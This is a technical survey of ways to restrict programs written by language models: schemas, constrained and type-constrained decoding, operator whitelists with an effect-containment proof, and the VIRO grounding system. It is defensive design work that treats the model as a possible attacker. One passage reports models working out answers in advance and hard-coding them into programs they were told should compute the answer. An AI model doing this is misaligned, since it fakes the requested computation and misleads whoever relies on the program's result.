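# Restricting what model-written programs may call: typed schemas, operator whitelists and unsupported conclusions

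## Programs instead of answers, and the ways they can be unsafe

Program synthesis means automatically producing a program from a description of what it should do. For most of the field's history, the description was a logical formula, and a search procedure looked for a program that satisfied it. Now the description is often a question in plain English, and a large language model writes the program. An interpreter, which is software that carries out a program's instructions, then runs it. The user sees the interpreter's result instead of an answer written by the model.

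When a model writes a program instead of an answer, designers can use other software to check the program before it runs and reject it, because a program is text in a fixed notation. How much safety this adds depends on what can go wrong, and model-written programs go wrong in largely unrelated ways.

### Why have the model write a program

A model can state a rule correctly and still misapply it. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a points system that doctors use to estimate the probability of a blood clot in the lungs. When they asked for a weight for each finding, the model returned the published points on all 20 repetitions. They then had it classify all 384 possible patient profiles, using prompts that didn't name the score. Its classifications agreed with the score 41.7% of the time when the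 prompt listed every finding as present or absent, and 62.6% of the time when it listed only the findings present. A minority of responses named the score and gave a total, which was right in 104 of 197 cases under the first wording and 89 of 97 under the second. Each total is a sum of a few small integers, which an interpreter would add the same way however the prompt described the patient.

The direct evidence that programs help is good but patchy. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), cites an early result in which Codex, an OpenAI model for code, improved from 23.1 to 61.2 on word problems with large numbers when it wrote programs instead of reasoning in prose. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, ran a more controlled comparison on 1,100 clinical calculations. They gave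 the model the same formula, patient values and note in both conditions, and had it either do the arithmetic itself or write a short Python program for an interpreter to run. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 90.53% with programs and 83.47% without. A 7-billion-parameter model gained about three points, which could have been chance, and a different model of the same size did worse with programs. The models in this comparison are all small, open-weight and well behind the current frontier, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the best systems gain.

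The same experiment included a library of 22 hand-written calculators. Given the correct patient values, the library was right on all 440 cases it covered and returned nothing on the other 660. The larger model's programs were right on 98.64% of those 440. So a verified calculator is still the better choice where one exists, and the model's programs mostly add coverage.

A program can also pass data directly from one tool call to the next, so the model doesn't have to copy it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, which concerns agents that call outside tools, gives this as one argument for code, since models may make mistakes when they copy large documents or complex data.

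None of this helps if the model works out the answer first and then writes it into the program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling, logic and planning problems. The models were told to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases they tried out solutions in their reasoning before writing it. Usually this only wasted effort, because the program still computed the answer itself. But 9% of the programs that ran copied some or all of the model's answer, and 47 of these simply printed it. When the model's answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search still got the right answer. An interpreter cannot detect this kind of error, because a wrong constant is as valid in code as a right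 one. Withholding the problem's values until run time removed 97% of this advance solving, with no loss of accuracy.

### The parts of a restricted system

A *schema* is a machine-checkable description of the fields, types and structure that an output must have. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide compares two settings for producing JSON, a common text format for structured data. Both produce valid JSON, but only one ensures that the output follows the developer's schema. A reply with a misspelt field name can be valid JSON and still break the schema.

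An *operator* is a named function that a program may call, for instance to read a record or compare two numbers. An *operator whitelist* (or "allowlist") is a closed list of operators, and the system rejects a program that calls anything else. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues built an interpreter with such a list. It offers a selection of Python's built-in functions, none of which can open a file or run further code, and lets programs import only the standard modules for mathematics, dates, times and calendars.

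A designer can also build a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task, instead of restricting a general language. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) follows the software engineering convention of specifying a DSL in three parts. The concrete syntax defines how programs look. The abstract syntax defines which elements exist and how they may connect. Well-formedness constraints add conditions on meaning, which might require a program to give a variable a value before using it.

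A *static check* examines a program's text before the program runs. The clinical interpreter uses one to reject certain Python constructs. Its five-second time limit can take effect only once the program is running.

Every guarantee depends on *trusted components*, the parts of the system that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about theirs. In their system, an agent writes programs in the language Scala. They trust the Scala compiler, their own function library, the runtime that executes the checked code, and an optional local model that handles confidential text. They treat the cloud-hosted model that writes the programs as a possible attacker, and they do not trust anything the agent reads from outside.

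A check must also be able to block output that fails it. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, places type checks and conditions on meaning around each call to a model. If these fail, the developer can have the layer return the raw output anyway so that the system keeps working. This is sensible for many products, but it means that the output is no longer guaranteed to have passed the checks.

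### From easier search to safer programs

Restrictions on synthesised programs are older than language models, and were first used to narrow the search for a program rather than to make it safe. In the classical problem, any program that met a logical specification was acceptable, which left an enormous space to search. In *Syntax-guided synthesis*, Alur, Bodik and colleagues (2013) gave a common form to several projects in which the user also supplies a template for the program. Their problem has four parts: a background theory such as integer arithmetic, a function f to find, a formula φ that f must satisfy, and a set L of permitted expressions, defined by a grammar. The task is to find an expression e in L such that φ is valid in the theory when e replaces f. They write that the grammar is there "to make the synthesis problem tractable".

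In one example from Alur and colleagues, f(x, y) must equal f(y, x) and must never be less than x. If the grammar permits only sums of x, y and constants, every candidate has the form ax + by + c, and none works. If b is not zero, some value of y makes the result less than x. So b must be zero, symmetry then makes a zero as well, and no constant is at least as large as every x. If the grammar instead permits comparisons and if-then-else but not addition, the short program "if x ≥ y then x, else y" is correct. A restriction can thus shrink the search or rule out every correct program.

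The search argument has weakened for language models. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave GPT-5, since overtaken by stronger models, one attempt at each of 148 syntax-guided problems. It solved 143, against 137 for cvc5, a leading symbolic solver, though cvc5 was much faster. On a separate set of 171 problems, which involved filling in missing parts of distributed protocols, GPT-5 solved 136 when its answers had to obey a grammar and 149 without one. An increase is expected because the unrestricted task is easier, but it means that the grammar was preventing some solutions. A verifier is still needed because model output carries no guarantee of correctness, and three of GPT-5's five failures on the syntax-guided set were complete but incorrect programs.

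A more practical motive for restriction was compatibility, since other programs had to read what models wrote. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a feature that makes a model's output follow a developer's schema, partly through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that could not lead to a valid output. A new model with the feature scored 100% on OpenAI's test of complex schemas, while an older model without it scored under 40%.

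*SPA* (2026) describes a domain-specific language for AI agents' plans, with safety as its stated aim. Its designers wanted a checker to decide whether a plan is safe without running it, so conditions cannot contain arbitrary computation and tool-call arguments cannot contain expressions. They also had the older aim of helping models write well-formed plans consistently, so they kept the set of step types small and uniform.

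### Harmful actions, leaks and unsupported conclusions

"Safe" covers at least three things here. A program may take a harmful action, meaning one that changes something in the world that it should not, such as deleting a file or cancelling a prescription. It may also leak data to someone with no right to see them. Odersky and colleagues point out that a leak need not involve any forbidden step, because an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in a later one.

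A program may also report an *unsupported conclusion*, one that the available evidence does not justify under the stated rules. It can do this without altering or disclosing anything, and the harm comes later, when somebody acts on the conclusion. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a company that accepts a software vulnerability report for investigation if it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory. An agent finds that the curator's review is missing and accepts the report anyway, without checking for the link. Even if the link exists, the acceptance is unsupported because no check has established that the report meets the rule.

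Khosravi and Huo built 480 tasks of this sort from public records on software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. An agent that could see the requirements still reported unjustified conclusions in 26.7% of the tasks. Adding an evidence gate, a separate component that rejects conclusions lacking the recorded checks, reduced this to zero. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, and a current one may well do better. Errors of this kind are also hard to notice. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, an evaluation on clinical data, the agent's code defined the patient group incorrectly and mishandled patients whose follow-up had ended early, but it ran without any error messages.

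### One record and five faulty programs

The following example is invented and is not medical advice. A patient takes a drug that can raise potassium in the blood. The record shows potassium at 6.1 mmol/L, and the laboratory took that reading 40 days ago. A written rule allows the conclusion "stop the drug" only if potassium is above 6.0 in a reading at most 7 days old. The model must write its program with five operators, which read a test, give its age in days, compare two numbers, combine conditions and report. A correct program looks like this:

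```
k      = read_test("potassium")
high   = compare(k.value, "above", 6.0)
recent = compare(age_in_days(k), "at most", 7)
report("stop the drug", when = all_of(high, recent))
```

The first condition holds and the second fails, so the program reports no conclusion. That outcome, *abstention*, is the right one for this record.

Each of the next five programs needs a different check to stop it, because none has the faults of the programs before it.

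```
A   k = read_test("potassium"
    report("stop the drug", when = compare(k.value, "above"))

B   k = read_test("potassium")
    place_order("stop the drug")

C   k = read_test("potassium")
    report(k.note)

D   k = read_test("potassium")
    report("stop the drug", when = compare(k.value, "above", 6.0))

E   k      = read_test("potassium")
    high   = compare(k.value, "above", 6.0)
    recent = compare(age_in_days(k), "at most", 70)
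    report("stop the drug", when = all_of(high, recent))
```

Program A is malformed because it lacks a closing bracket and its comparison is missing a number. Program B is well formed but calls `place_order`, which is not among the five operators. If the interpreter can access a function with that name, running the program ends the prescription before any doctor has read anything.

Program C uses only permitted operators. But `read_test` returns the laboratory entry's confidential note along with its value, and the program copies that note into a report whose readers are not allowed to see it.

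Program D does not disclose confidential information or place any orders. It reports "stop the drug" because 6.1 is above 6.0, but it does not check how old the reading is. Stopping the drug might be the best course for this patient, but under the rule, a reading from 40 days ago cannot establish that.

Program E does make the query, and it applies the rule exactly as the system encodes it. But somebody entered 70 days instead of 7 during *formalisation*, the translation of the written rule into a form that a machine can check. Since 40 is less than 70, the program reports "stop the drug". The encoded rule fully supports this conclusion, although the written rule gives it no support. The encoded rule is itself a trusted component, and comparing the program with it would reveal no fault.

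Slips like this one are plausible. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) audited the calculators behind a widely used medical benchmark and fixed over 20 errors, some of them in the formulas. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, working with a corrected version of the same benchmark, found that 28 of the 55 formula texts they had supplied to their models were wrong or incomplete, and had to rerun their experiments. Language models have also begun to do the encoding. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, a language-model pipeline turned two British clinical guidelines into 40 and 56 executable rules, any of which could contain a 70 where the guideline has a 7.

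## Constraining a program's form while it is generated

Constrained decoding can stop the model from writing Program A, the malformed one in the potassium example, so it never reaches an interpreter. Constrained decoding guarantees that a program has the required form, but its effect on the program's quality depends on the model and on how closely the constraint matches the language the model is writing.

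### How the mask works

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a character or short string from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns every token a probability, and the system draws a token and appends it to the text. Constrained decoding adds a check before the system appends the token.

The designer first supplies a grammar or schema, which defines the set L of valid complete texts. A half-written program is almost never in L, so the check has to ask whether some continuation would put it there. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define the set of such beginnings, the prefix language of L, as

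Lᵖ = { s : for some s′, the text s followed by s′ is in L }.

If s is the text so far, each step then runs as follows:

1. The model gives each token t a probability p(t | s).
2. The checker finds the valid continuations, which are the tokens t for which s followed by t is still in Lᵖ. The token that ends the output counts as valid only if s is already in L.
3. The mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
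4. The system divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalisation.
5. The system draws a token from the new probabilities and appends it.

Program A goes wrong after `read_test("potassium"`, where it starts a new line without closing the bracket. Suppose the model gives the new line a probability of 0.7 and the closing bracket 0.2. If the grammar allows only the bracket here, the mask removes every other token, and renormalisation raises the bracket's probability from 0.2 to 1.

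Every finished output is valid, because the text starts in Lᵖ, each step keeps it there, and generation can finish only when the text is in L. If generation hits a time or length limit first, the system is left with a fragment that may not be valid.

Step 2 is difficult because an ordinary parser or compiler accepts only complete programs, so it rejects a fragment even if more code could make it valid. The model's tokens also don't always match the grammar's symbols, which are units such as names, numbers and brackets. One token may hold part of a symbol, or the end of one symbol and the start of the next. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator called `bvand` that the model writes in pieces, starting with `b` and `v`. The parser advances only when a symbol is complete, so its state hasn't changed after `bv`. The lexer, the component that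 groups characters into symbols, has to determine that only `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` are still possible.

Mündler and colleagues deal with the mismatch by checking tokens character by character. Their system draws a token, tests it, and draws again only if the token fails, which produces the same probabilities as testing the whole vocabulary and masking the invalid tokens. With the smallest model they tested, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. When they instead tested every token at every step, each benchmark task ran past a five-minute limit.

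### What masking does to the probabilities

A mask removes tokens that make a valid output impossible, but it doesn't account for how likely a valid output is after each remaining token. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. Only 10% of the model's continuations after A (by probability) are valid, while all of those after B are. The mask blocks neither token because both can lead to a valid output, so A keeps its probability of 0.6.

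Now suppose the model wrote freely and the system kept only the valid outputs. Valid outputs starting with a have a total probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and those starting with b have 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The total is 0.46, so the probability that a valid output starts with a is 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13.

| | Token a | Token b |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a valid finish | 0.10 | 1.00 |
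| Share of the model's valid outputs | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Share under masking | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Masking therefore picks `a` more than four times as often as it should. It then restricts the text to the tenth of continuations that the grammar accepts, even though the model gave them a low probability.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general formula. Let h(s) be the probability that the model, continuing from text s without constraints, ends with a valid output. The correct probability of the next token t is p(t | s) × h(st) / h(s), where st is s followed by t. In the example, h is 0.1 after a, 1 after b and 0.46 at the start. Masking uses only whether h(st) is above zero. *AdapTrack* (2025) expresses the same target as a ratio. If one valid output is twice as likely as another without constraints, it should remain twice as likely with them.

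Computing h exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical, so the proposed remedies approximate it or work around it. One method, ASAp, records the dead ends it meets and steers later samples away from them, but it is slow. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, it took an average of 16.6 seconds per output on a set of small grammars, compared with 3.0 seconds for plain masking, and about 84 minutes for a single output under a full grammar for SQL, the database query language. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. It estimates the chance of a valid finish from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token, and the system multiplies the token's probability by that estimate. One version came closer than masking to the correct distribution on 11 of 14 grammars and took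 at most 1.25 times as long. The experiment used a 2023 model and measured closeness to that model's own distribution, so it doesn't show that the outputs were more often right. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself by reinforcement learning, with the grammar enforced and rewards for complete outputs.

Distortion may not be the main cause of lost accuracy in practice. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models and tasks in mathematics, science and logic, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. For these models, even a perfect correction of the mask would therefore leave most of the loss in place. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but enforcement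 could still cause large losses. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points on competition mathematics when the system enforced XML, and none when it enforced JSON.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that how much a requested format lowers accuracy depends on how close the model is to its limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on hard mathematics problems with or without JSON, while the stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON on harder competition problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON, although Lee and colleagues saw no loss in the same model on a different set of mathematics problems. The most likely reason for the difference is that Fan's schema was long and required a lot of working, and many of Haiku's answers reached the token limit.

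Both studies support letting the model reason in free text first and format the answer afterwards. In Fan's experiment, this recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with only a function call, its accuracy dropped from 60% to 10% because it wrote no reasoning. A system that has a model write programs should therefore constrain only the program and let the model reason freely before writing it.

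### From syntax to types

An ordinary grammar can make brackets match, but it can't ensure that a program defines a variable before using it, or passes text to a function that expects text. These errors are much more common than syntax errors. Mündler and colleagues studied programs that open-weight models wrote in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and found that about 6% of compilation errors were syntax errors and the other 94% were failed type checks.

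They give the example of a program that has stored a number in `num` and continues with `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text. A grammar would accept a comma and a second argument here, but the program would then fail to compile because `num` is still a number. Continuing with `.toString()` works because it turns the number into text. A checker therefore has to determine whether the expression can still become the right type, rather than reject `num` for having the wrong one.

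Mündler and colleagues track this with an automaton, a machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between states. Each state records the variables declared so far, their types, and the required type of the current expression. The automaton is a *prefix automaton*, meaning every state it can reach has a path to a complete, well-typed program. A partial program is therefore acceptable exactly when the automaton can read all of it.

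To preserve this property, the automaton must determine which types an unfinished expression can still take, or "inhabit". It searches a graph in which the points are types and the links are operations. From "number", the link `.toString` leads to a function that returns text, and calling that function leads to "text". If the search reaches the required type, the continuation stays available. The graph can be infinite, so the search skips very complicated types. Mündler and colleagues prove that every path the search finds is real, but the search can miss some paths, and the automaton then blocks a valid program.

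The evaluation used six open-weight models and two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from scratch, the type constraint cut compilation errors by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. A perfect syntax constraint would have cut them by 9.0% and 4.9%. Functional correctness, the share of programs that pass their tests, rose by only 3.5% in relative terms for programs written from scratch and 5.0% for translations from Python. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, compilation errors on HumanEval fell from 17 to 2 and the pass rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. The constraint increased the median time per task by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

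These gains depend on how the experiment used the constraint. The tool covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the constraint only to regenerate those that didn't. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the tool to every program, with the same six models, and functional correctness fell in almost every setting. At the lowest temperature, where a model's choices are least random, Qwen2.5 32B passed 72.3% of HumanEval tasks with the constraint and 82.3% without it. Even its compilation rate fell from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because constrained generation sometimes ran out of time or tokens.

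Biagiola and colleagues blame the tool's rejection of some valid programs. For example, the tool doesn't support calls to functions defined later in the program. In one task, the unconstrained model called a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defined it below the call. Under the constraint, the tool blocked that name after `is`, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that does something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit. Training Qwen2.5 32B to write programs that the tool accepts raised its score under the constraint to 77.6%, but the retrained model scored 82.0% without the constraint.

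They then turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a grammar that accepts every valid file. With this grammar, exact matches with the reference file rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B, and stayed at 62.5% for a newer 80-billion-parameter model. When they changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, which doesn't affect meaning, the newest model fell from 62.5% to 1.9%. Forbidding comments did no harm. The harm a restriction does therefore depends on whether the model habitually writes what it forbids, not on how much of the language it removes. A purpose-built language will leave out many things that models habitually write.

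### Pruning sets of programs by meaning

The type automaton took over 11,000 lines of code and enforces one kind of rule. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, POPL 2026) offers a framework for enforcing other rules about meaning. The designer supplies a parser, which turns text into a tree showing the program's structure, and one or more *pruners*. A pruner is a function that removes programs that break a rule from a set of possible programs.

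ChopChop's introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. The 2 may be a complete number or the start of a longer one such as 21, so ChopChop keeps both readings. It represents the infinitely many programs that could follow with a finite structure that refers to itself, much as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" describes all sums. One pruner removes programs that contain an even number, and another removes those with an odd total. `1+21` and others survive, so the model may continue. If the next token is another plus sign, the 2 is complete, so no program survives and ChopChop rejects the plus.

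For many rules, no algorithm can decide exactly whether a partial program can still be completed into an acceptable one, so pruners may approximate. A pruner that removes too little can let the model reach a point where no acceptable completion exists, while one that removes too much blocks valid programs, which is the fault Biagiola and colleagues found in the type automaton. As long as the check is exact for complete programs, no finished output breaks the rule.

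Nagy and colleagues tested three small models from 2023 at five temperatures. In one task the models had to rewrite a formula as an equivalent program, and in the other they had to write TypeScript that compiled. The table shows the total successes across all models and temperatures.

| Task | Attempts | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent program | 150 | 25 | 32 | 124 |
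| TypeScript that compiles | 1,110 | 570 | 534 | 868 |

The equivalence task shows that a grammar can guarantee little. One model started its reply with "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", and the grammar accepted this as a series of function calls. The equivalence pruner rejects it because a program full of undefined names can't be equivalent to the original. The TypeScript result is weaker evidence, because most of the gain came from one model that produced no compiling programs without help, and a program that compiles may still be wrong. The checks were also slow. For the largest model, they added 228 to 323 milliseconds per token on the TypeScript task, where generating a token took 81 milliseconds.

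### Checking afterwards and retrying

An alternative is rejection sampling, which lets the model finish, checks the complete program, and tries again if it fails. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that this causes no distortion, because the outputs that pass follow the model's own distribution over valid outputs. In the earlier example, token a would start 13% of them. But it may take any number of attempts to get a valid program.

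The average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by the probability that an output is valid. In the example, that is 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2. A model that produces valid programs 98% of the time needs 1.02 attempts on average, and one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs 1,000. In a version of the equivalence task without markers around the code, Nagy and colleagues got no correct programs from 150 unconstrained attempts, but got 118 correct programs with ChopChop.

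Retrying is easier to build, since an ordinary compiler can do the checking. It also works with commercial models that return only text. Constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the provider of such a model has to build it in. A retry can also show the model what went wrong. Mündler and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 32B 292 HumanEval programs that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's messages. The model's repairs passed the tests for 65.4% of the programs, and for 71.2% when the type constraint was applied to repairs that still didn't compile.

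When a capable model writes in a familiar language, it is probably best to let it generate freely, check the program, and apply the constraint only if the check fails. Constraining from the start makes more sense for a weak model, or for a small language whose grammar the designer can write out completely. The complete check is worth running in either case, because a constrained output may have been cut short. If no attempt passes, the system should return no program.

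### Valid form, wrong values

Output that follows a schema can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from documents into JSON that followed a schema. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its individual values were correct, and 48.6% of its responses were entirely correct. No model got more than 83.0% of the values right.

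The strict scoring gave no credit to a model that wrote "United States" where the answer key had "American", or that listed the right items in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on a softer measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The models were also tested with reasoning switched off where possible, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, many of the errors were real. In one record, a meeting transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, and a model returned 25 to 35, which fits the schema equally well.

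Singh and colleagues also had the providers enforce the schema for three models, on 115 meeting transcripts. Without enforcement, 18% to 24% of values were correct, and enforcement changed that share by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Enforcement makes little difference here because a schema that requires a number accepts any number, even a wrong one.

The same limit applies to the programs in the potassium example. A trusted party must set the constraint, because anyone who can edit the grammar can make a harmful program valid. Even then, a grammar for the example's notation stops only program A unless it also lists the operators. Program B's call to `place_order` is valid if the grammar accepts any name before an opening bracket. Accepting only the five operators there prevents the model from writing that call, but programs C, D and E remain valid because they call only those operators.

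## Whitelisting the operators a program may call

A designer can enforce an operator whitelist by checking the finished program, so it works on text from any model, including a hostile one, whereas constrained decoding requires control over how the model writes. The whitelist stops program B, which tries to cancel the prescription, and it allows a short proof about what programs can do. The proof's usefulness depends on which operators are on the list.

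### Checking the calls

A checker can enforce the list in five steps.

1. It parses the program into a *syntax tree*, in which each node is one construct, such as a number, an assignment or a call. Program A has an unclosed bracket, so it fails here.
2. It compares the kind of each node with a list of permitted kinds. If the language has no loops, for example, a loop node fails.
3. It looks up the name in each call. Program B calls `read_test` and `place_order`. The second name isn't among the five operators, so the checker rejects the whole program.
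4. It compares each call's arguments with the operator's signature, which gives their number, names and types. It also confirms that an earlier line defines every variable.
5. If everything passes, an interpreter that contains only the listed operators runs the program.

*A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (Chuang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict whitelist for programs that answer questions about a merchant's transactions. Each answer is a single expression made of literal values, arithmetic, comparisons, indexing and calls to registered names. The checker rejects imports, assignments, calls to a function that is itself computed, and *attribute access*, the dot notation through which Python code reaches the functions attached to a value. The interpreter starts with Python's built-in functions removed, so an unlisted call would fail even if a bug in the checker let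 it through. A compiler can also do much of this checking. In *LACUNA* (2026), a model-written snippet runs only if every name in it refers to something available at that point in the surrounding program and the types match.

Argument checks catch a missing number but can't distinguish between two values of the same type. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) has a model translate agents' instructions into calls to a limited set of functions, so that software can search them for malicious behaviour. In one example, `parse_json` received a file's name instead of its contents. Both are text, so the call passed the checks, and a later stage had to reconnect it to the step that read the file.

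Models often call unlisted functions by mistake. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) tested ten open-weight models on the 275 documented functions and classes of a power-grid simulation library, using four-option questions about which names were real and which were fabricated. The best model averaged 53.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. If `place_order` were fabricated, an ordinary interpreter would fail on reaching the line that calls it. The whitelist matters more when the function exists, or when earlier lines have already changed something.

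The whitelist check should cover the whole program before any of it runs. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), a system for running model-written Python, compares the program's syntax tree with a permitted grammar but enforces some of its limits statement by statement. In the paper's worked example, a plan makes two permitted tool calls, one of which adds an entry to a database, and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the plan when it reaches the forbidden line, after the earlier calls have run.

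Some systems list what is forbidden instead. *MoMHa* (2026) bans over a dozen Python modules along with functions such as `exec` and `open`, and lengthens or shortens the list according to the risk of the task. *SpatialClaw* (2026) searches the syntax tree for unsafe constructs, then searches the text for ways of writing files that the first search can miss. A banned list has to cover every dangerous function, including those that future versions of a library add. A whitelist rejects anything its designer didn't think of, so it typically fails by blocking something useful.

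Shinde and colleagues compared the two approaches on 470 unsafe and 164 safe programs. STELP blocked all the unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the safe ones. CodeShield, a tool from Meta that looks for known bad patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones. The comparison favours STELP because they wrote its whitelist from the fewest permissions the safe programs needed. A list written before anyone saw the programs would probably have blocked more of the safe ones.

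### The guarantee and its premises

Let W be the whitelist. For each operator o in W, let E(o) be the set of all effects that o can have, whatever its arguments. An effect is anything that reaches beyond the program's own variables, such as reading a record, changing a file or sending a message. For every program p that passes the check, the guarantee is

effects(p) ⊆ the union of E(o) over all o in W.

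The proof is by induction on the number of calls the program has made. Before the first call there have been no effects, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after n calls. Until the next call, the program only does arithmetic, stores values and chooses between branches, none of which has an effect. The next call must be to some operator o in W, and its effects lie in E(o), so the claim holds after n + 1 calls. Since every effect occurs after a finite number of calls, the proof also covers loops, including infinite ones.

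In the potassium example, `read_test` reads laboratory entries, `report` shows text to the report's readers, and the other three operators have no effects. No program in this language can place an order, so nobody has to inspect each program to rule that out. The union can be smaller still. *From User Interface to Agent Interface* (Ran, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a language, used at the messaging service WeChat, whose programs merge parts of screen descriptions to shorten them for AI agents.

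The proof depends on three premises:

- Only calls have effects. Attribute access can break this premise, because in Python merely looking up an attribute may run code.
- Every call reaches a listed operator. A running program must not be able to extend the list or give a listed name a new meaning.
- E(o) is complete. It has to include everything that o does through other software, so somebody has to know that software well.

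The guarantee doesn't cover running time. Shinde and colleagues found that deadlocks and some endless loops passed the check on the tree, and only a time limit stopped them.

Whitelisting an operator also does not ensure that it gives the right result. Chuang and colleagues let a model write new operators for the whitelist and tested their admission procedure on 138 deliberately broken variants of 14 operators. Checking only that an operator ran within the restricted language admitted 129 of them. Comparing each variant with a second, independently written version of the operator caught all 138. When the second version contained the same bug, the comparison was useless, but tests such as "the totals for each buyer must add up to the overall total" still caught 128 of the variants.

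### Operators that can do almost anything

The guarantee is true of any list. If one operator can do nearly everything, though, it excludes nearly nothing.

An operator that evaluates text as code can have the effects of any program its evaluator can run. If the evaluator is ordinary Python, the union of the operators' effects grows to include everything the surrounding process can do. The designer can avoid this by making the operator pass the text to the same checker and restricted interpreter that handle the outer program. The induction then covers the inner program too, so the union doesn't grow.

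An operator that accepts a free-form query, such as `run_query(text)`, can do whatever the database permits for the account behind it. The checker passes every query as one permitted call with one text argument, whether the query looks up a single value or deletes a table. Only the database's permissions limit what the query can do, so they become a trusted component. A read-only account prevents deletion but still exposes every table the account can read. To restrict queries further, the designer can parse each query and check it against a separate whitelist, or offer narrow operators like `read_test`, which takes only the name of a test.

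The effects of an operator that calls another model depend on which tools that model can use. If it has tools, E(o) includes all their effects, and the whitelist on the outer program doesn't restrict how the model uses them. If it can only return text or a label, the operator has few effects, though whoever hosts the model receives the data in the prompt. The returned value may still be wrong, which the proof doesn't address.

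### VIRO: operators that check their own results

VIRO depends on operators of this last kind. It looks for the object in a picture that matches a phrase, and can abstain if there is no such object. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *VIRO*, have a language model write a program from 11 operators, in which every line has the form `VAR = OP(...)`. For "the person to the left of the elephant", a program could be:

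```
PEOPLE       = FIND(object_name="person")
ELEPHANT     = FIND(object_name="elephant")
LEFT         = FIND_DIRECTION(object=PEOPLE, reference_object=ELEPHANT,
                              direction="left")
FINAL_RESULT = RESULT(object=LEFT)
```

A validator checks operator names, required arguments and the order of definitions. It also rejects any line that redefines a variable, accepts only certain values for arguments such as `direction`, and requires `RESULT` on the last line and nowhere else. When a program fails, the model gets a short error message and tries again, for up to five rounds.

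The operators also check their own results while the program runs. `FIND` first runs an object detector to get boxes that might contain an elephant. Detectors often report absent objects with high confidence, so `FIND` then checks each box with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches text. CLIP compares "elephant" with each of a set of common categories, one at a time. `FIND` keeps the box only if the average probability of "elephant" across these comparisons reaches a threshold, which Park and colleagues set separately for each label. `FIND_DIRECTION` applies a geometric test to the boxes' positions. If any operator is left with no boxes, the program stops and VIRO abstains.

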